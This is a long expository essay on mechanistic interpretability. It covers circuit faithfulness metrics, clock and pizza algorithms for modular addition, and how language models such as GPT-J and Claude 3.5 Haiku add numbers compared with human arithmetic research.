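A faithful circuit can still omit half of the mechanism. If a model has two copies of a circuit and needs only one, either copy alone will pass the faithfulness test. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to perform similarly after the same components are removed from both, so |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K within the circuit. If the circuit includes only one of the two copies, removing that copy leaves the circuit empty, while the model still works. Researchers can't try every K, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million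 subsets. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

Minimality requires every part of the circuit C to contribute. For each part v, there should be some set K of other parts such that removing v in addition to K makes a large difference, measured by |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|. Every head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. That threshold is low, and it shows that some heads contribute very little.

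All these scores depend on how researchers disable a part of the network, which is called ablation. They can set the part's output to zero, replace it with an average, or replace it with the output from another prompt. Suppose the full logit difference is 3. The circuit contributes 2, and a part outside it contributes 1 by signalling that some name occurs twice. Setting that part's output to zero leaves 2, for a faithfulness of 67%. But a name occurs twice in every test sentence, so replacing the output with its average over those sentences leaves the full 3, and the same circuit scores 100%. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over sentences with three different names.

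Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices, including whether to disable a whole head or only one of its connections, and at which tokens. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same choices. When they varied the choices for known circuits, the scores often changed considerably. A score such as 87% therefore depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit, and it can't be compared directly with a score from another paper.

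A plausible account can also score badly. Many models complete repeated text. For example, after "Aunt Sally" has appeared once, they predict "Sally" after the next "Aunt". In the standard explanation, one head records which token came before each token, and a second head uses this record to find what followed "Aunt" last time. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) tested this account on a two-layer model by corrupting every path into the second kind of head that the account treats as unimportant. The account explained 28.2% of those heads' effect, on a scale where 0% is no better than ignoring the heads altogether. Adding some of the omitted paths raised this to 48.6%.

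### What the methods can reach in large models

Researchers no longer have to trace every circuit by hand. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) is a software library that finds feature circuits and intervenes on them, and its developers have tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) identifies a limitation of existing automated methods, which treated a component as equally relevant at every token, and proposes a way to distinguish between positions.

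Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used feature-based tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

One reason is that attribution graphs take attention patterns as given. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that earlier word. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose 1945 from three options for the year the Second World War ended, the graph did not show how it identified the right option. For tasks that depend on finding the right item in a text, the graph therefore omits the most important step of the algorithm.

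The labels researchers give to features can also be inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues chose twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them, so a label such as "say 'during'" is too general for any one feature. In arithmetic, where they could check a feature on every two-digit sum, they found they had mislabelled several features.

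The graphs' predictions also become less reliable across more layers. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the replacement model and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Identifying an algorithm with many steps requires accurate predictions across many layers, so the evidence is weakest for the longest chains of steps.

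These problems remain in late 2026. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems, and warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. Reasoning models add a further difficulty, because an attribution graph explains one token on one prompt and these models may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Tracing such a model's algorithm would mean connecting many graphs through the text it writes between them.

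## What is the clearest case of an algorithm recovered from a network?

The most complete account of an algorithm inside a network concerns small transformers that learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Hours on a twelve-hour clock add this way. Seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock, so 8 + 7 = 3 modulo 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, it had to output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so the correct answer for 100 and 50 is 37. There are 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the others, which suggests that it had memorised the training sums. After about 10,000 passes through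 the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Memorising the training sums can't explain correct answers to new ones, so the network must have learned a method.

### Adding by rotation

The method is to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. Let P be the modulus and k a whole number called the frequency, which determines how far apart consecutive numbers are. The number n sits at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/P. For each of a few frequencies, the network does the following:

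1. It turns a into the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines them using the angle-addition identities:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, it computes

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The network then adds up the results of step 3 over all its frequencies to get the logit for c. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. This happens at every frequency when a + b − c is a multiple of P, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

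Take 8 + 7 on the twelve-hour clock with k = 1. (Twelve isn't prime, but the arithmetic is the same.) Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Their coordinates are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−0.87, −0.5). Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. That is the point at 90°, where 3 is. In step 3, the answer 3 scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. Modulo 113, the neighbours would score 0.998. A second frequency helps. With k = 5, consecutive hours are 150° apart, so 2 and 4 are now far from 3:

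| Answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The best wrong answers now trail the right answer by 1 instead of 0.13. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score −1.97.

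### The evidence for the formula

Nanda and colleagues first looked for repeating waves in the weights. The network's embedding, the table that turns each number into its initial list of activations, could have contained any mixture of 56 frequencies. Only six were noticeably present, and later parts of the network used five of them. The output weights read almost entirely from ten directions in the MLP's activations, two for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), where w is the corresponding frequency, explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activations.

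The formula as a whole also fits the network's outputs. The network produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 addition problems, or about 1.4 million logits in total. A weighted sum of the five cosines, with only five adjustable coefficients, accounts for 95% of their variance.

Ablations confirmed that the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the network's loss (its penalty for giving the right answer a low probability). Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the network's other computations did not help it. When the researchers replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with values calculated from simple formulas in sines and cosines, the loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change.

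The algorithm's formation was also visible during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, accuracy on new sums hardly moved, but the network steadily came to use the five frequencies to compute its answers. Someone looking only at those answers would have missed the change. The sudden improvement in accuracy came later, as the network lost what it had memorised.

### The clock and the pizza

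Step 2 multiplies cosines and sines, but an MLP can't directly multiply its inputs by each other. Its neurons add up weighted inputs and, in these networks, replace negative totals with zero. Attention can multiply, because a head scales what it takes from one token by an amount that can depend on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what a network does when attention can't multiply in this way. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one standard and one whose attention heads always gave every token the same weight. Both got every sum right and placed the numbers on circles.

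They called the rotation algorithm the clock, and found that the network with fixed attention used another one, which they called the pizza. It starts from the same two points but averages them instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

For 8 and 7 on the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint is (−0.68, −0.68), in the direction of 225°. For 11 and 4, which also make 3, it is (0.18, 0.18), in the direction of 45°. The two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line through it. Every pair with the same answer has its midpoint on one such line, so the network has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, much like finding which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in. Doubling the angle does this, since 450° and 90° are the same direction, and that is where 3 sits. Absolute values are enough for an approximate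 doubling, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two neurons can compute an absolute value between them. The resulting score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it makes some sums harder than others. The right answer scores 0.97 for 8 + 7 but only 0.26 for 11 + 4, while the clock gives it 1 in both cases. For 8 + 2, the two numbers are opposite each other, so the midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but some nearly are. The network uses several circles, which helps because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, it got 33% of sums right, and with three it got 91%. The clock network needed only three circles to get 100%.

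Zhong and colleagues used three measurements to tell the algorithms apart:

- **Fit.** On a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the clock formula explained 75%.
- **Gradient symmetricity.** This compares how a logit changes when the point for a moves slightly with how it changes when the point for b does. A pizza network averages the points first, so the two changes should be the same. In a clock network, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The similarity was 99% for the fixed-attention network and 33% for the standard one.
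- **Distance irrelevance.** This is near 0 if the right answer's logit depends mainly on a − b, as in the pizza, and near 1 if it doesn't. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

Measuring gradient symmetricity requires access to the inside of the network, but the other two are patterns in its logits. The networks therefore agree on every answer but differ in how strongly they favour it. An observer could not tell them apart from the answers alone, but probably could if given the logits as well.

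Zhong and colleagues then varied how much freedom the attention heads had. As freedom increased, networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched later. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms on different circles, and others used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, had clearly circular embeddings. Their threshold was strict, so some of the rest may have been nearly circular, but Zhong and colleagues did not explain how these networks worked. Even so, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found circular structure and calls it a robust regularity. Circular structure also appears outside toy networks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that the language model Llama-3.1-8B reuses one set of circles to add numbers, months and weekdays.

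### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of one algorithm. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. For example, if an hour on the clock is a multiple of 3, it must be 3, 6, 9 or 12. If it also leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, it must be 3, because the only other hours with that remainder are 7 and 11.

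A prime modulus such as 59 doesn't allow exact clues like these. Instead, each neuron is active when the answer is among a set of numbers that are close together on its circle. Neurons with different frequencies respond to different sets, and only the right answer is in all of them. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only as the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. When the modulus was 66, which has factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that gave exact clues.

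This is compatible with much of what Zhong and colleagues found. McCracken and colleagues define an abstract algorithm as a template that can be implemented in different ways. Their example is breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of connected points, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that clock and pizza circuits may compute the clues in very different ways. "Combine rough clues until one answer is left" is a real generalisation, with a testable prediction about the number of frequencies, but it leaves the steps that produce each clue largely unspecified.

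Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice. A network using the clock adds the angles before its MLP, so the inputs to the MLP's neurons should trace out a circle. They examined one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong's team had published, and found that these inputs filled a disc in both, as expected for the pizza. They then trained hundreds of networks of each design and got very similar results from the two designs. Neither gradient symmetricity nor distance irrelevance always separated them.

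This is good evidence against the original account of step 2, but it doesn't show that the two designs compute in the same way. The differences were small but statistically significant on every measure. In the standard transformers, a few neurons also received a wave that depended directly on a + b, which is what a clock would supply. The designs may therefore differ in degree, with attention doing a little of the multiplication and the MLP doing the rest.

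The same paper suggests that all the networks it studied factor a single map, from two points on a circle to the point for their sum, through different intermediate representations. Some of these networks keep a and b separate instead of averaging them. But the map is modular addition itself, and computing it through different intermediate representations is a reason to say that the algorithms differ.

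Researchers still disagree about whether clock and pizza are distinct algorithms. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, treat them as distinct, and found only the rotation algorithm in networks that receive the two numbers separately. When they changed the rule that adjusts the weights during training, the number of neurons effectively involved rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256, but the algorithm stayed the same. They count this as one algorithm in circuits of different sizes, which seems right, because spreading a computation over more neurons doesn't add or remove a step.

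Some apparent differences come from the method of analysis. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to need every frequency, which suggested an unrelated algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that only a few frequencies remain once the numbers are reordered. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network arranges numbers by their exponents and adds the exponents on a circle.

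### Rival accounts of the same network

The dispute over clocks and pizzas is partly about which differences matter. In a related case, two teams studied networks of the same design, trained to combine two shuffles of five cards into one, and described incompatible mechanisms. Combining shuffles, like modular addition, is a group operation.

Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that networks trained to combine shuffles use a generalised form of the rotation algorithm, in which the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the networks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in one simple case that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. In their account,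 a typical neuron receives one signal from each shuffle, and the signals cancel when the combined shuffle puts a particular card in a particular position, so a neuron that fires rules out that placement. Five cards and five positions make 25 such tests, which are enough to identify any order.

They tested this by replacing the neurons' usual response, which discards negative totals, with the absolute value. Their account predicts that this change would lower the loss, because a neuron would then fire whenever the signals failed to cancel. The loss did fall, which the matrix account does not predict.

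Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on a network they knew could not work the way Stander's team described, and got results in the same direction. They proposed a third explanation that combines elements of the other two, and tested it with proofs. If an explanation is correct, a program should be able to use it to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every input. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. It gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks. The explanation based on card positions gave no guarantee for any of them, though this could be because Wu's team translated it into a program too cautiously.

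A proposed mechanism can pass the tests used to support it and still be incomplete, even when the network is tiny, its function is known and every possible input is available.

### Equivalence between networks, and with people

Clock and pizza networks give the same answers to all 3,481 sums modulo 59, so they are weakly equivalent. They are not strongly equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense, because their functional architectures differ. A network with fixed attention can't use its heads to multiply. In the experiments that varied attention, changing the available operations changed which algorithm the networks learned, which illustrates Pylyshyn's point that an algorithm presumes an architecture.

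Architecture aside, whether the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm depends on what counts as one step. They go through the same states if turning two positions into a direction that indicates their sum is a single step, but not if averaging two points and doubling an angle are separate steps. Once researchers have settled what counts as a step, they can answer the question with evidence, as when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked whether the sum of the angles was present before the MLP.

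Neither algorithm resembles any known human method, despite the clock's familiar name. To find the time seven hours after 8 o'clock, a person might count forward hour by hour, or add 8 and 7 to get 15 and then subtract 12. The network does not count, and it represents 15 and 3 as the same point on each of its circles, so it has no separate state for 15.

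## Do language models add the way people do?

Networks trained only on modular addition never need to carry. A pretrained language model learns ordinary addition as a by-product of predicting text, and to complete "36 + 59 =" it must get both digits of 95 right, including the 9, which depends on a carry. Psychologists have timed people on sums like this since the early 1970s, so we have plenty of human evidence to compare with the model's circuits.

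### Magnitude and remainder

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, on sums of two numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. They examined how each layer's output changed the logit of every possible answer. For 15 + 93, some layers raised the logits of all the numbers near 108. Others raised the logits of numbers across the whole range that have the same remainder as 108 when divided by a given number, such as all the even numbers when dividing by 2.

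Any pattern of logits across the possible answers is a sum of waves. Waves with long periods pick out a region of the number line, and waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 pick out a remainder. Zhou and colleagues removed one kind or the other from the outputs of the attention heads, the MLPs or both, and measured how many sums the model still got right:

| Outputs filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
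|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

In this model, the MLPs supply the magnitude of the answer, and the attention heads contribute more than the MLPs to the remainder. The model's errors fit this account. With the long waves removed from the MLPs, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Removing the short waves from the attention heads instead led to errors of less than 6.

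The short waves came from pretraining. GPT-2 small, trained from scratch on sums, got 54% right. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the number embeddings of a pretrained model and trained everything else from scratch, it got 100%. The pretrained model had already learned from predicting text to represent numbers partly by their last digit.

### A helix for each number

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models, without fine-tuning them, on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. All three encode a number such as 36 as a single token.

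They found that nine quantities capture most of what these models use about a number when adding: the number itself, and its two coordinates on each of four circles, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions. They call this representation a helix, because a line combined with a circle makes one. They propose that the models add by rotation, using the angle-addition formulas of the clock. On the circle of ten, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of 5. On the circle of a hundred, the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The smaller circles determine the last digit.

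To test the representation, they ran a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the state at that number's token with the point on the fitted helix for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the complete state for the right number. A polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by 3.09.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the final token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. They could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that would connect the two input helices to the helix for the sum. That multiplication distinguishes the clock from the pizza, so their evidence supports a sequence of intermediate states but does not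 show which of the two algorithms, if either, produces it.

### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion from nearly the same models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final token, where MLP neurons do the rest of the computation. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for this step.

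Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Suppose other neurons do the same for numbers that end in 8, and others for numbers below 165. Then 158 is the only number whose logit they all raise. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and an automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. It counted a match when the overlap between the inputs that activated the neuron and the inputs the heuristic covers exceeded 0.6, so many of the matches are approximate.

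Disabling all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on problems the rule does not cover. Disabling neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than disabling as many neurons from rules that did not apply, so the rules affect the answer.

The circuit's faithfulness score of 0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because it is based on the ratio of the right answer's logit to the highest logit. If the right answer has a logit of 19.5 and a wrong neighbour has 20, the ratio is 0.975 even though the model gets the problem wrong.

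Despite the paper's title, a bag of heuristics is an algorithm in the sense that it is a procedure with intermediate states. The network applies many rules at once, adds up their support for each possible answer and picks the answer with the most. This resembles the template that McCracken and colleagues proposed for modular addition, in which rough clues combine until one answer is left. Nikankin and colleagues rule out only a general method like column addition, which works for numbers of any length. They add that models that read one digit at a time might give a different result.

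### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two main paths. The first approximates the sum, with features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" leading to a feature for "a sum near 92". The second finds only the exact last digit, with a feature that detects a 6 and a 9 leading to features for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

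Anthropic's researchers tested the paths by suppressing features in the model. When they suppressed the features for the first number's final 6, the answer changed to 98, which had the same tens digit as before but a different last digit. When they suppressed the features for the approximate size of the two numbers, the last-digit path was largely unaffected.

The model also uses the feature for 6 and 9 outside written sums. The feature was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998. To evaluate (4 + 5) × 3, the model used features for 4 + 5 to reach 27, although the same features also pushed it towards answering 9.

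Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this kind of reuse on a larger scale. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three. They then took calculations that a model got right as code or words but wrong as symbols, and copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

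This is good evidence that the formats share the last part of the mechanism, but weaker evidence that they share the whole calculation. Many of the neurons respond to properties of the result, so copying their activations from a successful run may just put the answer in place. The neurons' roles also vary somewhat between formats. In Llama 3 8B, only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons fell into exactly the same families of rules in all three.

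### Do the accounts conflict?

Waves and rules can describe the same neurons. A neuron that fires for even numbers follows a wave with a period of two, and one that fires for results between 150 and 180 may respond to the peak of a much longer wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of such waves. Replacing the real inputs with these sums preserved about 75% of the performance. Other rules could account for the rest. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, some features detect sums that start with particular digits, which a few waves cannot describe well. The helix also works less well outside addition. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, it preserved less of what the model used than a general-purpose statistical summary did.

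The studies disagree more definitely about where the remainder comes from. In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL it comes mainly from attention, while in GPT-J the MLPs seem to do the arithmetic. The studies used different measurements as well as different models. Zhou and colleagues measured what each part contributes to the final logits. In GPT-J, a few late attention heads take the finished sum from earlier MLPs and pass it to the output, so a measure like Zhou's would attribute the MLPs' work to these heads.

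In all four accounts, the network computes a rough size and an exact remainder in parallel, then combines them. The accounts differ on the steps that produce each part, and those steps matter for a comparison with people.

### Carrying in longer sums

In the two-path account of 36 + 59, no step produces a carried 1. The approximate path determines the tens digit if its error is less than five. This method becomes impractical for ten-digit numbers, which a model has to write out over several tokens. The model usually writes the leftmost digit first, before any of the columns that determine the carry.

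Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, a model that reads and writes single digits, adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the totals of the columns to the right, starting with the nearest, this quantity is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

and the correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

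If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy, the model should make mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues found that errors were common near 1 and 2 and rare near 1.5. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 gave a good fit. Noise that small would almost never push a true value of 1.51 across a whole number, but it would push 0.97 past 1 about 27% of the time, making the model carry when it shouldn't.

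Wen and colleagues also shifted the final layer's activations along the direction from a carry of 1 to a carry of 2. The model's answer changed after a smaller shift in cases near a boundary than in cases far from one. This supports the view that the carry is continuous at the end of the computation, although they did not trace the circuit that produces it. They also predicted each digit from probes of the model's activations. Supplying the true carry raised accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%, while supplying the true column total raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry was the less reliable of the two.

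Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. A model got 1% of products right when the digits were run together, while the best of three models got 89% when the digits were separated by spaces. The space before each digit of the answer gives the network a position where it can prepare that digit, and they found the carry represented there as an angle on a ring. When they swapped in the state from another problem with the same column total but a different carry, the digit in one of the middle columns changed by the predicted amount in at least 95% of cases. Because the column totals matched, the test doesn't show whether the network stores the carry itself or a total that already includes it. The swap worked less well in other columns, because the network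 first assembles the carry at a neighbouring position.

These models show that a transformer can learn to represent and use a carry, or something equivalent, within a single forward pass. However, they were trained on examples chosen to include many carries, so a general language model may not learn the same method.

Large commercial models have had similar trouble with carries. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones have replaced them, so the error rates are out of date, but the types of error are more informative. Two types accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

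In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three and other lengths leave a shorter group at the end.

In a close-carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. These errors were much more common than other carrying mistakes, and they occur when Φ is near a whole number, as Wen's account predicts. Bie and colleagues found that they occur roughly independently. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 2% error rate, it would have a 74% chance of getting a sum with 15 close carries right.

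### How people add

Guy Groen and John Parkman, in *A Chronometric Analysis of Simple Addition* (1972), timed first-graders on single-digit sums. Response time increased by about 400 milliseconds for each unit of the smaller number. This suggests that children start from the larger number and count up by the smaller, so that 2 + 6 takes two counts. Sums of two equal numbers, such as 4 + 4, did not follow this pattern, and children seemed to remember them.

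In adults the increase was only about 20 milliseconds per unit, far too fast for silent counting. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults remember the answer nearly every time but count about 5% of the time, at the children's speed of 400 milliseconds per unit. The average increase would then be 5% of 400, or 20 milliseconds per unit, even though nobody counts that fast.

Mark Ashcraft and John Battaglia questioned the counting part in *Cognitive Arithmetic* (1978). They asked adults to judge whether sums were correct, and found that response times rose faster than linearly as the sums grew. The square of the sum predicted the times best. They concluded that adults search a memory network in which larger sums take longer to reach. Later researchers confirmed that adults are slower and less accurate on larger sums, but continued to argue about the cause of this "problem-size effect". One explanation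 is that people practice small sums more, since these come up more often in children's textbooks.

One difficulty is that averages combine different methods. In *The Perils of Averaging Data Over Strategies* (1987), Robert Siegler watched children from kindergarten to second grade add numbers and asked them after each sum how they had done it. Averaged over all trials, their solution times closely matched what would be expected if they counted up from the larger number, but the children reported using that method on only 36% of trials. They also remembered answers, counted from one, broke sums into easier ones, or guessed. The smaller number predicted solution times well only on trials where the children said they had counted up from the larger one.

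Adults use several methods too, even for single-digit sums, so there is no single human method to compare a model with. In *Selection of Procedures in Mental Addition* (1996), Jo-Anne LeFevre, Gregory Sadesky and Jeffrey Bisanz found that university students reported remembering the answer on only about 70% of single-digit sums. On the rest they counted or used decomposition, for example turning 9 + 6 into 10 + 5. They did this more often for large sums, which explains part of the problem-size effect. In *Cognitive Arithmetic Across Cultures* (2001), Jamie Campbell and Qilin Xue found that Canadian students of non-Asian origin were slower at simple arithmetic than Canadian students of Chinese origin and students educated in China, relied more on procedures, and were less efficient even when they remembered the answer.

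Carrying makes larger sums harder. Ansgar Fürst and Graham Hitch (2000), in *Separate Roles for Executive and Phonological Components of Working Memory in Mental Arithmetic*, had people add three-digit numbers while doing a second task that required switching between two sequences. The second task impaired their addition more when the sum had more carries. Repeating a word aloud mainly impaired people who could no longer see the numbers. Carrying thus seems to need attention, and people hold the problem itself partly as inner speech.

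### Comparing the steps

People and Claude 3.5 Haiku both rely on memory for 6 + 9, but they retrieve different information. A person recalls 15, writes down or remembers the 5, and carries the 1. The corresponding feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku indicates only that the sum ends in 5, and the model estimates the tens separately.

People and language models also both have access to rough size and to remainders. Adults reject 3 + 4 = 13 faster than 3 + 4 = 8, because 13 is further from the answer. Lester Krueger and Elizabeth Hallford found in *Why 2 + 2 = 5 Looks So Wrong* (1984) that people are also quicker to reject a wrong answer if it is odd when the sum should be even, or the reverse. This is quite close to what Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL. But the human evidence comes from people checking answers they are given. When adults produce an answer themselves, they usually seem to retrieve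 or calculate it, and there is little sign that they combine an estimate with a remainder.

The order of steps differs more clearly. Column addition finishes the ones before the tens, because the tens need the carry. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the two paths run in parallel and combine near the end. Some people first find a number close to the answer, for example by working out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 = 96 and then subtracting 1. Their 96 is the exact answer to an easier sum, and they correct it by an exact amount, whereas the model's "near 92" is an estimate.

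Language models and people also both mix methods when they add, but the similarity holds only at a coarse level of detail. Siegler's children and LeFevre's students used several methods, but they generally used one at a time and turned to another when memory failed. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found all apply within one forward pass, and the network adds up their effects, whereas no individual child adds by combining dozens of rules at once.

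Language models and people may make similar addition errors for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues report that when GPT-J added numbers after seeing four examples, 93% of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten. Someone who forgets to carry is also off by ten, but their answer is always too small, and the mistake can happen only when there is something to carry. A forgotten carry therefore can't explain 89 as an answer to 41 + 38, while an estimate that is off by ten could produce 89 or 69. Zhou and colleagues report the size of the errors but not their direction. Knowing the direction would help distinguish the two explanations.

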